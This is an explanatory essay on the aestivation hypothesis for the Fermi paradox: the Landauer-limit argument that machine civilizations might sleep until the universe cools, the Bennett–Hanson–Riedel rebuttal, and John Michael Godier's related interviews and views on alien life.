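# John Michael Godier on the aestivation hypothesis and alien machine civilizations

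## Why would a machine civilization wait for the universe to cool?

John Michael Godier is an American science fiction author and science communicator who makes documentary videos about future technology and the prospects for advanced alien life. The aestivation hypothesis, which involves both subjects, proposes that advanced civilizations are dormant now and will use their stored resources when the universe is colder.

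The aestivation hypothesis is one of many proposed answers to the Fermi paradox, which is that alien civilizations seem likely to exist but there is no sign of them. Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The Milky Way has about 300 billion stars, and the observable universe has hundreds of billions of galaxies, so even if very few stars gave rise to a civilization that spread, something built by one of them ought to be visible.

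The economist Robin Hanson reasoned that at least one step between dead matter and a civilization that spreads visibly through space must be very improbable. He called this step, or steps, the Great Filter. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why the filter's position matters in *Where are the aliens?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). The absence of visible aliens is a warning for humanity if intelligence is common and tends to wipe itself out, but not if life or intelligence hardly ever gets started, because humanity is then already past the filter.

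### The argument

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a quiet sky needs no filter to explain it if the aliens are asleep. Aestivation means sleeping through a summer that is too warm, as hibernation means sleeping through winter. The paper takes its title from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. Stuart Armstrong was Sandberg's colleague at Oxford, and Milan Ćirković also worked at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. The paper appears with two dates because the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* published it in an issue dated 2016, under the slightly shorter title *That Is Not Dead Which Eternal Lie*, while the preprint dates from April 2017, with May 10 on its title page.

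Armstrong and Sandberg had argued in earlier work that a civilization could use the material of one solar system to send colonizing machines to almost every other solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. The first civilization to start would reach the most solar systems, so an early one could control enormous amounts of matter and energy long before anybody on Earth was looking. It would then have to decide what to do with them.

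Nobody knows what a machine civilization would want, but Sandberg and colleagues think this matters less than it seems. A civilization that values happiness needs resources to run happy minds, and one that values knowledge needs resources to produce and store it. Even if a civilization values actions for their own sake, any action that makes a difference changes some information. So they treat the capacity to process and store information as a fair measure of how much value a civilization can create, whatever it values.

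Some computer operations use energy in proportion to the temperature of the surroundings. The universe is getting colder, so a joule will yield more computation later than it does now. A civilization that wants as much computation as possible should therefore expand early, secure its resources, and wait to use them. Because the expansion is brief and the sleeping civilization is compact and gives off little energy, an observer in the present sees nothing.

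Parts of this idea date back to at least 1979, when the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that living things could hibernate to stretch their energy in an aging universe. Sandberg and his coauthors came to the idea by asking what the best possible future for a civilization would be, and only afterwards noticed that it might explain why we have not detected aliens.

Sandberg and his co-authors argue that people prefer good things soon largely because they may not live to see later ones. A civilization mature enough to span galaxies has presumably dealt with most of what could kill it, so it would have less reason to object to waiting a trillion years. It would also miss little by sleeping. Sandberg said in the interview that after a hundred spiral galaxies and a hundred elliptical ones, there can't be many surprises left. And if the civilization's minds can be paused, they wouldn't experience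 the wait at all.

### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer put a floor under the energy cost of forgetting. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit into surroundings at temperature T costs at least

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

Entropy is a measure of disorder, or of missing information, and a bit that could equally well be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before, so that entropy leaves the memory. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. If they are already in equilibrium at temperature T, they can do so only by absorbing heat equal to T times the entropy they gain. The minimum is therefore kT ln 2, which must be supplied as work. The bit loses the same entropy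 at any temperature, but colder surroundings need less heat to absorb it. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, derive the minimum energy for erasure in the same way, although they reject the argument Sandberg and his coauthors build on it.

Physicists argued over the principle for decades, but experiments have since supported it. *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) lists tests with colloidal particles, optically trapped particles and tiny magnets. In each, the heat fell towards kT ln 2 as the experimenters erased more slowly. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the first test, in which a particle sat in one of two wells that represented 0 and 1. The experimenters drove it into a chosen well and calculated the heat it gave off, which was greater when they did this faster.

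*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, a 2025 review, also covers asymmetric memories, in which one well gives the particle more room than the other. Erasing such a memory can take less work on average than kT ln 2, the figure for a symmetric bit. That doesn't help a waiting civilization much, since the work still scales with temperature. A bigger reservation is that the aestivation argument extends to temperatures around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, far below what any laboratory has reached, so using the formula there rests on extrapolation from the second law.

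### How cold, and how long a wait

The relevant surroundings are the cosmic background radiation, left over from the early universe. Its temperature halves each time distances in space double. In *The Evolution of the Cosmic Microwave Background*, Zibin, Moss and Scott (2007) trace its cooling from about 3,000 kelvin, when it separated from matter, to 300 kelvin when the universe was about 15 million years old and 2.7 kelvin today. It now cools by a millionth of a kelvin every 5,000 years.

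That is a small effect, but the expansion is accelerating, so in the long run distances grow exponentially and the temperature falls as T = T₀e⁻ᴴᵗ, where T₀ is today's value and H is the expansion rate. The temperature approaches a minimum, called the de Sitter temperature, because an observer in otherwise empty accelerating space still sees a faint thermal glow. Once the background radiation is colder than that glow, the glow masks it. Sandberg and colleagues put the minimum at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin.

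By Landauer's formula, erasing one bit at 2.7 kelvin takes 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 2.7 × 0.693, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. At the de Sitter temperature it takes about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so the same energy erases 10³⁰ times as many bits, which is the paper's headline figure. In the paper's example, the Earth, converted wholly into energy and used in the cold era, would power more computation than the entire observable universe would if it were converted today. The Earth's 5.9 × 10²⁴ kilograms times 10³⁰ is about a hundred times the 6 × 10⁵² kilograms the paper gives for the universe.

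The paper's waiting time of 1.4 trillion years looks like a slip. It comes from the formula t = H ln(T₀/T_dS), where T_dS is the de Sitter temperature. The formula cannot be right as printed, because H is a rate and the result should be a time; ln(T₀/T_dS) should be divided by H. At the expansion rate behind the paper's minimum temperature, 1/H is 14.4 billion years, so the temperature drops tenfold every 33 billion years, and thirty such drops take about 1 trillion years. Allowing for the slower expansion rate of the far future brings the total to roughly 1.2 trillion. Zibin and colleagues, whom the paper cites for its cosmology, also have the background radiation reaching its minimum temperature when the universe is about 1 trillion years old. The error makes little difference to the hypothesis, because a civilization prepared to wait 1 trillion years could presumably wait 1.4 trillion.

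The universe's minimum temperature also gives a sleeping civilization a date to wake up. If the universe cooled without limit, waiting another day would always allow more computation, so the civilization would never wake. The aestivation paper calls this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Computing early is very inefficient, even if a trillion years is a small part of a very long life, because the computation each joule allows grows exponentially, and nearly all of the possible computation comes at the end.

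### Refrigerators and reversible computers

Refrigerating its computers instead of waiting would not save a civilization energy. According to "That is not dead which can eternal lie," the paper that proposed the aestivation hypothesis, cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings takes work, and the most efficient course is to connect it to the coldest heat bath nature provides. Textbook thermodynamics illustrates this with a computer running at 0.027 kelvin, a hundred times colder than the sky around it. Each erasure releases a hundredth of the heat it would at the sky's temperature of 2.7 kelvin. But for every joule even an ideal refrigerator removes from the computer, it has to deliver 100 joules to the sky, and the other 99 come from the civilization's energy stores. The total energy per erasure is kT ln 2 at 2.7 kelvin, the same as without a refrigerator.

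Bennett and colleagues object that ideal cooling wastes no energy, since a civilization can recover the energy it put in by letting the machine warm up again. Their main objection is that a civilization need not put its entropy into the background radiation.

Sandberg and his coauthors note in a footnote that very large black holes are already far colder than the cosmic background. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, and they estimate that the background will take 520 billion years to fall below that. If a civilization could use such a black hole as a heat sink, Landauer's formula implies that it could perform about 10¹⁶ times more erasures per joule today than the background allows. This is far less than the 10³⁰-fold gain from waiting, but it would be available now, and the paper doesn't explore the idea further.

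The other way around the Landauer limit, in principle, is reversible computation, which never erases information. In the standard method, the machine keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the whole calculation backwards until it is in its original state. It then needs energy only to set the input and write the output. A civilization that computed only in this way would seem to need hardly any energy, and so would have no reason to wait for the universe to cool.

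The authors reply that correcting errors requires erasing bits. Heat occasionally knocks a stored bit over the energy barrier between 0 and 1, and a bit can also cross by quantum tunnelling, without the energy to climb the barrier. Error-correcting codes can find the damage, but repairing it means discarding the record of what went wrong, which is an erasure. The machine can delay this by swapping the damaged bit for a blank spare, but the spares eventually run out, and resetting each one takes kT ln 2 of energy. Making new blank memory takes the same energy per bit.

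Reversible computing therefore reduces the energy needed for computation, but that energy still depends on temperature. In the cold, errors are rarer and each takes less energy to correct. The chance of a thermal error is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier, so halving the temperature roughly squares an already small probability. The benefit stops at about 10⁻⁸ kelvin in the paper's model, because below that, tunnelling limits the storage of bits regardless of temperature.

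### What the wait would buy in practice

The aestivation paper gives 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the universe would reach in about 270 billion years, as another sensible point to wake up. It uses the same temperature for what it calls a more realistic system. The table applies Landauer's formula at that temperature, taking 1/H as 14.4 billion years.

| Temperature | Cost of erasing one bit | Erasures per joule, relative to today | Wait |
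|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 1 | none |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 9.6 × 10⁻³² J | 270 million | 280 billion years |
| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 10³⁰ | 1 trillion years |

A gain of 270 million is still a large reward for waiting, but it is more than twenty orders of magnitude smaller than 10³⁰. Readers who read only the abstract will not learn this.

A working computer can't reach the lowest possible temperature because it gives off heat. The paper models a civilization as a sphere with a radius of 50 megaparsecs (about 160 million light-years), the size of a supercluster of galaxies. Using one watt across that volume would keep it at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, some 10¹⁹ times warmer than the de Sitter minimum, though it could still erase 3.8 × 10³³ bits a second. To run close to the minimum, it would have to pause for about 10¹⁷ years after every erasure while the heat escaped. Even without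 getting that cold, a civilization with a fixed store of energy can perform more erasures in total by running at lower power, and minds whose sense of time follows their computing speed would not notice the slowness.

The paper works three cases for a civilization that burns the ordinary matter of a supercluster:

- Running near the minimum, it achieves 10¹¹⁵ erasures, with the enormous pauses.
- Running at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, on the output of one large power station, it achieves 10⁹³ over 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years, provided that protons last that long.
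- If it has to finish within 10³³ years, before protons decay, it runs hotter, at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin. The paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures here, but the energy is the same as at 10⁻⁸ kelvin and the temperature is only 760 times higher, so the figure should be about 10⁹⁰.

### Do the sleepers have to be AI?

The civilization that Sandberg and colleagues describe must be able to regulate what they call its "mental speed", but it does not have to be a machine civilization. They offer two ways to regulate that speed. Its members might exist as software on hardware with an adjustable clock, which they could slow or stop, or they might hibernate in some stable state. The first option covers both artificial minds and digital copies of biological creatures.

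The waking phase is harder to reconcile with biology. The human body works at around 300 kelvin, and the whole benefit of waiting comes from computing at a tiny fraction of one kelvin. A civilization could sleep in biological form and wake as software, or it could stay biological and hand its computing to machines, but either way something other than living tissue has to compute at those temperatures. The plan also needs machines earlier, including self-replicating probes to gather resources and automatic systems to watch over them. "Machine civilization" is a fair description of the result, as long as it doesn't imply that the machines replaced anybody.

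### What the authors say must hold

Sandberg and his coauthors list six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity. A lead of a billion years would be ample for taking over the local supercluster.
2. Those civilizations can expand over large volumes and control what is in them.
3. They have solved their coordination problems, so that no faction wakes early and helps itself. The authors ask for very good coordination, not perfect coordination.
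4. A civilization can hold its territory against others, including newcomers that evolve inside it.
5. The fraction of mature civilizations that aestivate is not zero. The authors call this a soft requirement, and they argue only that aestivation is a likely strategy.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible. They regard this as the key assumption, because without it the hypothesis would not explain an empty-looking sky.

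If either of the first two fails, they point out, the Fermi paradox has another answer, either that no civilization developed early enough or that none can spread.

They also discuss premises that are not on the list. A civilization that could turn energy directly into something it valued, without computation, would have no reason to care about temperature. The assumed cosmology could also be wrong. In a "Big Rip", where expansion becomes infinite at a finite date and tears everything apart, a dormant civilization would have to use its stores before the end, but the authors expect that date to be so remote that waiting would still be worthwhile.

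## What has John Michael Godier said about aestivation and machine aliens?

There is no known video, episode or transcript in which Godier discusses the aestivation hypothesis. He has said a good deal about why we see no signs of aliens and how artificial minds might be involved, and in one interview a guest described a similar idea.

Godier was born in the mid-1970s and is from St. Louis. His books include *Supermind* and *The Salvagers*, and he runs two YouTube channels. He posts his own video essays on the channel that carries his name and interviews guests on Event Horizon. According to Wikipedia's *John Michael Godier*, the essay channel had 481,000 subscribers in October 2025 and Event Horizon had 325,000.

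Much of Godier's output is interviews, so an idea aired on Event Horizon is often a guest's and not his. Isaac Arthur is the most likely source of confusion here, since he also makes videos about the far future and has been on the show several times. *Hibernating Aliens* (2022), about how and why extraterrestrial empires might hibernate unseen in the galaxy, is from Arthur's channel, Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur (SFIA), and was not made by Godier.

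Godier interviewed Robin Hanson in 2023. Hanson had co-written the 2019 comment that rejects the thermodynamics of the aestivation hypothesis, but the advertised subject was his "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand fast and visibly change the regions they occupy. According to the episode description in the show's podcast listing, *John Michael Godier's Event Horizon*, the first civilization to expand keeps going until it holds most or all of the usable space, and it could be on its way here unseen. The description doesn't mention sleeping aliens. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković are not among the guests in that listing, which runs from early 2023 to spring 2024.

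### Quiet, efficient and cold

Paul Gilster, who writes about interstellar flight on his website Centauri Dreams, was the guest who came close. His Event Horizon episode, *Alien Probes, the Fermi Paradox, and What We’re Missing with Paul Gilster*, must date from 2026, because he mentions that people have just flown around the Moon again.

Godier suggested to Gilster that the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use, is only one measure of advancement. He said a civilization might become harder to detect as it advances, because it is efficient and therefore quiet. Gilster agreed, adding that computation works best in the cold, so a non-biological culture might move outside the large, bright galaxies, where it would be too faint for us to notice. Godier did not respond to this point and turned to Przybylski's Star. A Russian team had reported signs of elements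 heavier than uranium in the star's light. Godier said that if the report is right, it means either an alien civilization or an unknown nuclear process, and he complained that hardly anybody had looked into it since.

Gilster's machines move to colder places, while those of Sandberg and colleagues wait for the universe to cool, which could gain them much more. By Landauer's formula, a computer that moved from surroundings at 27 kelvin to the emptiest space between the galaxies, where the background radiation keeps everything at 2.7 kelvin, could erase ten times as many bits per joule. To do much better, it would have to find something colder than the background, such as a very large black hole, or wait. Moving also gives a culture no reason to be idle, since it could start work on arrival.

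Godier's remark about efficiency describes a civilization that is awake and works with little waste, while an aestivating civilization is quiet because it has postponed its work. An efficient civilization could still gain by postponing its work, since Landauer's principle applies even to an ideal machine.

Earlier in the conversation, Gilster had praised a book about the Fermi paradox by Milan Ćirković, who co-wrote the aestivation paper. He also mentioned Stephen Webb's book of 75 proposed solutions. Godier replied about Webb, who he thought had since passed 100, and said his own count, including variations on a theme, had reached 140.

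### The answer Godier prefers

Godier thinks the length of his list shows that the question is "very unconstrained", meaning that there is too little evidence to rule much out. He has discussed the growing number of solutions with Webb in an interview, and they are both billed on *where is everyone?*, a three-hour Fermi paradox compilation. When asked to choose a solution, though, he has given much the same answer for years, that intelligent life is extremely rare.

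He defended it in 2019 in a debate with Fraser Cain, the publisher of the astronomy site Universe Today. The science communicator Skylias moderated the debate on Event Horizon, and Matthew Williams reported on it in Universe Today's *Fraser and John Michael Godier Debate the Fermi Paradox*. Godier told Williams by email that it had hardly been a debate, since Cain thinks intelligent life probably doesn't exist elsewhere, while "I merely believe it's so rare that we'll never see it."

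During the debate, Godier was content with the idea that the Great Filter lies between simple life and complex organisms. Life on Earth appeared early but stayed single-celled for more than 3 billion years, so the step to complex life may be much harder than the origin of life. He liked this answer because it leaves a universe "teeming with life," as Universe Today quotes him, in which intelligence occasionally occurs, even if intelligent species never meet. Cain pointed out that the filter could also lie in humanity's future.

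Godier told Gilster that his view was a "completely unscientific" gut feeling, though one based on an informed opinion. His evidence was that only one of Earth's many species had become technological, and that this had taken billions of years. Gilster expected some kind of life in almost every solar system, but only one to ten active civilizations in the Milky Way, because he suspected that technological civilizations do not last long. He said that this was also a hunch.

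Before the 2019 debate, Godier also suggested to Cain that the universe may be infinite, in which case other civilizations must exist somewhere, and even exact copies of Earth. Cain admitted that he had no counter-argument. But the most distant light we can see comes from matter that is now about 46 billion light-years away, and a civilization far beyond that would be invisible to us whether or not it was aestivating. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying factors such as the share of planets that develop life. Godier called it "an exercise in banging your head against a brick wall", because nobody knows enough of the numbers to plug in.

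If Godier is right that intelligence is rare, aestivating civilizations are not needed to explain why we see no aliens. But rarity alone is enough only if it is extreme. Godier told Gilster that other intelligence is probably "just too far away", but distance is a weaker barrier if Armstrong and Sandberg are right about how far one civilization's machines could spread. A single early civilization within that range could have reached the Milky Way long ago, so Godier's explanation requires that there was no such civilization, or that there was some reason why it did not spread.

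He tentatively offered one such reason in 2019. If a planet such as Mars lost its other life, its viruses might survive and evolve to infect any later arrivals, and colonists could carry home a disease that killed everybody. Cain called such worlds "planet bombs". The viruses would endanger living explorers, but hardly the self-replicating probes that the aestivation paper relies on.

### Where the machines come in

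Several of Godier's answers involve machines. The videos listed with the Webb compilation include a 13-minute one on "the AI farm hypothesis" and a 14-minute one on the idea that all alien civilizations become nanotechnological. The titles reveal little about the arguments, but his conversations are more informative.

In the Gilster episode, Godier described a probe of the kind Ronald Bracewell proposed in 1960, which carries information to another solar system instead of sending it by radio. Such a probe might have been parked near Earth for a billion years, waiting for someone to talk to rather than for lower temperatures, as in the aestivation hypothesis. Once humanity was ready to talk, it could hand over its makers' encyclopedia and a record of the last billion years of Earth's natural history. Godier thought this would be the ultimate in altruism, and he noted that the makers might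 no longer exist.

In his darker version, the probe's first communication is an electromagnetic pulse that knocks humanity "back to the stone age", because its makers don't want an artificial general intelligence to escape from Earth. If probes did this everywhere, only one civilization would advance far, and all the others would see an empty sky. In the scenario as Godier and Gilster developed it, the probes probably came from a single early civilization that wanted to stay dominant.

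A sleeping civilization with stores to guard could also use probes that disable rising civilizations. But neither Godier nor Gilster suggested that the civilization behind the probes was asleep, and their scenario works just as well if it is awake.

In the 2019 debate, Godier argued that, given infinite space and time, particles would eventually form a mind purely by chance, known as a Boltzmann brain. He pictured it as a giant supercomputer that comes from nowhere, decides that the universe is dead and pointless, and simulates a universe of its own. Like the aestivation paper, this idea puts a vast computer in a lifeless cosmos. But nobody planned Godier's computer or saved up energy to run it, and he used it to explain how we might be living in a simulation, not why aliens are silent.

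In a separate video, Godier considers whether an AI singularity explains the Fermi paradox. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself. The science fiction site SFcrowsnest summarizes the idea in *Does an inevitable A.I. Singularity explain the Fermi Paradox?*, saying civilizations that reach this point may abandon their bodies and exist purely as digital beings, with no trace that anybody could find. This is the site's wording, so it is not evidence that Godier believes this happens.

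Godier thinks AI on Earth has moved faster than people expected. He told Gilster that nearly twenty years earlier, the physicist Michio Kaku had rated AI below a cockroach, and that today's systems were well past that level. In his view, nobody foresaw that art and creative work would be among the first things AI took on. AI clones of Godier himself are already online.

### Why waiting is a different answer

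A civilization that turns itself into software still needs energy, and its computers give off heat, so becoming digital doesn't by itself make it invisible. SFcrowsnest gives no reason why digital beings would leave no trace. Under the aestivation hypothesis, the reason is that computing now is wasteful, so they have stopped. The two answers can be combined, because a civilization could go through a singularity and then shut itself down to wait for the cold. But the singularity answer doesn't require the civilization to have gathered matter from other galaxies first, or to have any plans for a trillion years from now.

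In another family of answers, aliens exist but see no point in contacting us. In 2019, Event Horizon's *Why Intelligent Life in the Universe May Be Hidden with Isaac Arthur* discussed part of this idea, along with self-replicating probes and machine civilizations. According to the show's description, hoping for giant beacons that broadcast in every direction was "in a way wishful thinking", partly because it is hard to see why a civilization would use so much energy on a signal. A deliberate message would more likely be subtle and aimed directly at us.

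The energy objection is much stronger for a civilization that plans to wait. A one-gigawatt beacon uses about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joules in a year. By Landauer's formula, that energy would be enough to erase about 10³⁹ bits today, but more than 10⁴⁷ once the universe has cooled to 10⁻⁸ kelvin.

Lack of interest in humanity explains only why aliens haven't contacted us. An uninterested civilization could still build huge structures around its stars, and astronomers might see them. An aestivating civilization is supposed to be inactive as well as silent.

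A sleeping civilization could also be interested in others. When Skylias asked in 2019 whether aliens would bother with us, Godier and Cain answered that it depends on what the aliens want. They said a civilization that was curious or watching for threats would find it worthwhile to look for other intelligent life. A sleeping civilization with a galaxy's worth of fuel to protect would have good reason to watch for threats, even if it never communicated with anyone.

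## Does waiting buy more computation?

Sandberg and his coauthors assumed that a civilization uses up energy when it erases bits. In 2019 Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that it uses up negentropy instead, and that a bit of negentropy can erase exactly as much today as it will in a trillion years. Bennett, a physicist at IBM, had published the 1973 article from which the aestivation paper takes its method of reversible computing. Hanson was the economist who proposed the Great Filter, and Riedel was a physicist at the Perimeter Institute in Canada.

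### Entropy and negentropy in bits

Because entropy measures missing information, it can be counted in bits. If nobody knows anything about the contents of a 1,000-bit memory, its entropy is 1,000 bits, the most it can hold. If every bit is known to be 0, its entropy is zero. Negentropy is the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could hold, so the memory full of 0s has 1,000 bits of negentropy and the unknown one has none.

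A reversible computer fills up with random bits when it corrects errors. Suppose it keeps three copies of every bit and takes a majority vote. In a 2014 thread on the Extropy mailing list, *for the fermi paradox fans*, Sandberg pointed out that a gate destroys information if it outputs only the winning value. To stay reversible, it must also output two more bits, so that the three originals can be reconstructed. Errors make these extra bits unpredictable, and the computer has to store them.

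Suppose the computer has collected 1,000 random bits and has a store of 1,000 blank ones. It swaps them, one for one. Its own memory is now blank, the store is full of random bits, and the total entropy is still 1,000 bits. A second swap would undo the first, so the operation destroys no information and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for it, whatever the temperature of the sky. Saving the 1,000 blank bits for a trillion years would not give the civilization any more of them.

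Nature does not supply memories full of zeros, but it does supply hot things and cold things, which serve the same purpose. Take two identical blocks, one at 400 kelvin and one at 100 kelvin, each of which needs one joule to warm by one kelvin. An ideal heat engine between them turns part of the heat leaving the hot block into work. The work drives a machine that pushes entropy out of the computer's memory and into the cold block. All the energy ends up back in the blocks, which finish at 250 kelvin. Their combined entropy has risen by

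ln(250² / (400 × 100)) = 0.446 joules per kelvin,

or about 4.7 × 10²² bits, and that is how many bits the civilization can erase. Landauer's formula still holds at every step, but T is the temperature of the cold block, not of the sky.

### Where the original argument goes wrong

The aestivation paper doesn't set out a full model of its thermodynamics, so Bennett and colleagues built one in which its conclusion would be true. It has four parts:

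- a memory tape that gradually fills with errors;
- a reservoir that can supply a great deal of work but absorb almost no entropy;
- an unlimited heat bath that cools on a fixed schedule, standing in for the cosmic background;
- a machine that uses work from the reservoir to pump entropy from the tape into the bath.

Once the tape is full, its entropy can only go into the bath. Landauer's formula then applies at the bath's temperature, so the civilization gets more erasures by waiting for the bath to cool.

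To behave like this, the reservoir would have to resemble a system that is much hotter than everything around it and has very few possible states, separated by enormous energy gaps. But ordinary matter has a vast number of possible states, and today's universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium and could take in more entropy. According to the comment, the original argument rests on a confusion between a reservoir's energy and its free energy, the part that can do work. The two blocks illustrate the difference, because they have as much energy at the end as at the start but can no longer drive an engine.

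Hanson had been making this argument for decades. In *Re: the ultimate refrigerator*, a 1997 exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai, he wrote that anything a civilization could do by erasing bits in the cold it could also do in the warm, using a heat engine to transfer the free energy. If erasing bits really took less energy in the cold, he said, a machine could erase them there, reverse the operation in the warm, and gain energy on every cycle, which would be perpetual motion. Dai (1997) asked whether a heat engine does just that. A heat engine does gain energy on every cycle, but each cycle also brings the temperatures of the warm and cold bodies closer together, which uses up their negentropy, and the engine stops when none is left.

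### How big are the stores?

If today's stores were small, the comment would be correct but matter little in practice. The largest stores are potential black holes. As Hanson told Dai, a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, while that of ordinary matter grows only in proportion to mass.

The aestivation paper assumes that its supercluster has energy equivalent to about 2 × 10⁴⁵ kilograms of matter. By the standard formula, a single black hole of that mass has an entropy of about 10¹⁰⁷ bits. The paper's "more realistic" civilization, which waits until the temperature falls to 10⁻⁸ kelvin, could perform 10⁹³ erasures. Only the civilization that runs near the universe's minimum temperature exceeds the black hole's figure, with 10¹¹⁵ erasures. So in principle, a black hole that could exist in the present era could store 10¹⁴ times as many bits as the more realistic civilization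 could erase.

Radiating heat into a black hole would be slow, though. Dai calculated that if a civilization surrounded a black hole of the Sun's mass with an inward-radiating shell at 1 kelvin, the hole would take in 6.5 × 10²³ bits a second, at a power of 6.2 watts. That is only 2.7 times as many bits per joule as the open sky allows today. A colder shell would send in more bits per joule, but the power it radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature.

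### When waiting does pay

Bennett and colleagues agree that a civilization would eventually have a reason to wait, but only after it controlled all the matter it could reach well enough to prevent unwanted heat flow. It would also have to use up every difference within that matter, until everything was at the same temperature. The only difference left to exploit would then be between the matter and the sky. That difference grows as the sky cools.

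For a store with heat capacity C and temperature T_R, under a sky at temperature T, the comment gives the maximum number of erasures as

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

If the store is at 300 kelvin, the second bracket is about 105 at the sky's current temperature. When the sky cools to 10⁻⁸ kelvin, the bracket is 3 × 10¹⁰, or 285 million times as much, and at the universe's minimum temperature the gain is about 10³⁰. The critics' own equations therefore reproduce the aestivation paper's headline figure for a civilization that has only this store left to use.

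At that stage patience matters a great deal. A "greedy" civilization runs its engine at once, which cools the store to the temperature of the sky, and then runs it again whenever the sky gets a little colder. These later rounds add very little, because the number of erasures in each depends on the square of the temperature drop. If the civilization runs the engine twice as often, it gets twice as many later rounds with a quarter of the erasures in each, so their total halves. If it ran the engine continuously, it would get nothing beyond the first round.

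Even then, Bennett and colleagues see a way to postpone the wait. The civilization could build a large insulated box containing only background radiation, and run its engine between the warm store and the box. The entropy goes into radiation that the civilization controls, so it can reverse the process later. It can keep building boxes until it runs out of matter. The cooling of the sky is therefore another reason to seize matter, including inert matter that would otherwise be useless.

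The comment's reasoning about when to wait is not specific to computers. It would also apply to a civilization that wanted to rearrange galaxies as works of art, which would lose negentropy to friction rather than to computing errors.

### What Sandberg has said

Hanson raised the main objection with Sandberg in the 2014 thread, before the aestivation paper came out. He argued that free energy is the limited resource: "Energy is conserved, so you don't actually ever have to spend it." Sandberg accepted that a computer could swap its errors into a blank memory. But he asked how anyone could reversibly put a bit into the cosmic background, and he suspected that making materials for future error correction would take more free energy now than in the far future, because the universe is warmer now.

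Both points were reasonable. Hanson answered the first by calling the background a big reservoir, in effect a memory full of zeros. The argument in the 2019 comment is more careful. There, entropy that escapes into the open sky is lost for good, and the boxes are a way to avoid this problem. On the second point, Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a civilization could erase information using an ordered store of something other than energy, such as the spins of particles. They added that making such a store presumably takes work "unless it can be found naturally untapped". According to the comment, stores of negentropy are already everywhere, in ordinary matter that hasn't reached equilibrium.

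Bennett and colleagues sent Sandberg their summary of his argument before criticizing it, and he confirmed privately that the summary was fair. But Bennett and colleagues warn readers not to assume that the original authors endorse the model used in the criticism.

In April 2019 Wiblin and Harris added a note to the page for their interview with Sandberg, saying that a new paper "strongly disputed" his theory and claimed it was based on a misunderstanding of the physics of computation. They didn't say who was right. There is no known published reply from Sandberg, Armstrong or Ćirković, and no known repaired version of the argument. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours about his planned book *Grand Futures*, Sandberg imagined making a contract to be woken after as much as a trillion years, once the universe suited him better. But he was illustrating how hard it is to make promises over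 such periods, not defending the thermodynamic argument.

### Is there still a reason to wait?

Bennett and colleagues have the stronger argument about sleep. A civilization doesn't have to stay dormant until the far future to benefit from a much colder sky. It can compute now with the negentropy around it, keep the waste heat in its own stores, and still use those stores once the sky has cooled. By the comment's equations, that last stage may still provide most of its total computation.

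The best argument for restraint is that waste heat might leak. A joule that escapes into today's sky powers far fewer erasures than it could have at the end of the wait. A civilization that wants as much computation as possible would therefore give up any project that leaked even slightly more than doing nothing would, and the comment leaves open how good insulation can get. But stars keep shining into space while their owners sleep, and a civilization that stayed awake could use that light before it escaped.

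Bennett and colleagues suggest, half seriously, that dark matter could be the ideal way to store mass. Its motion hardly increases entropy, so a civilization able to make dark matter could keep most of its mass in that form and convert it back when needed.

A civilization may also have reason to compute slowly. In the most realistic models of reversible computers, running at a finite speed creates a kind of friction, and the entropy this produces per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. But errors build up with time. If an operation takes time t, the total negentropy it uses has the form a/t + bt, where a represents friction and b the error rate, and this is lowest when t = √(a/b). A civilization short of negentropy would compute at that speed, which might be very slow. Hanson points out in his blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that the need to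 compute slowly is a reason to start as early as possible. He also expects any civilization with something to lose to stay active enough to detect attacks and respond to them.

The more recent *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that critics have attacked aestivation over its opportunity costs as well as its thermodynamics. It argues that a rational machine civilization need not choose between sleeping and expanding, because it could do most of its computing in efficient places close to home while using few resources to send probes and archives to nearby stars.

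Even the eventual gain from waiting is uncertain. Bennett and colleagues treat the sky as an unlimited heat bath, but a civilization of finite size can exchange heat with only a finite number of the radiation's modes, or patterns of vibration. They say this could undermine both the aestivation argument and their own rebuttal. The radiation also takes longer to carry heat away as it thins out. The full 10³⁰-fold gain depends on radiation with energies of around 10⁻³⁵ electronvolts, while experiments have shown only that the photon's mass is below 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts. If photons have any mass, even one far too small for those experiments to detect, the calculation might have to change.

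## Would waiting civilizations be invisible to us?

Bennett and colleagues deny that a civilization has to sleep to benefit from a colder universe. Even if they are wrong and waiting does help, sleeping aliens alone wouldn't explain why we see no signs of aliens. Stars burn fuel and galaxies lose matter while the aliens sleep, so a patient civilization might act now to limit these losses, in ways we could see.

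### What a sleeper loses

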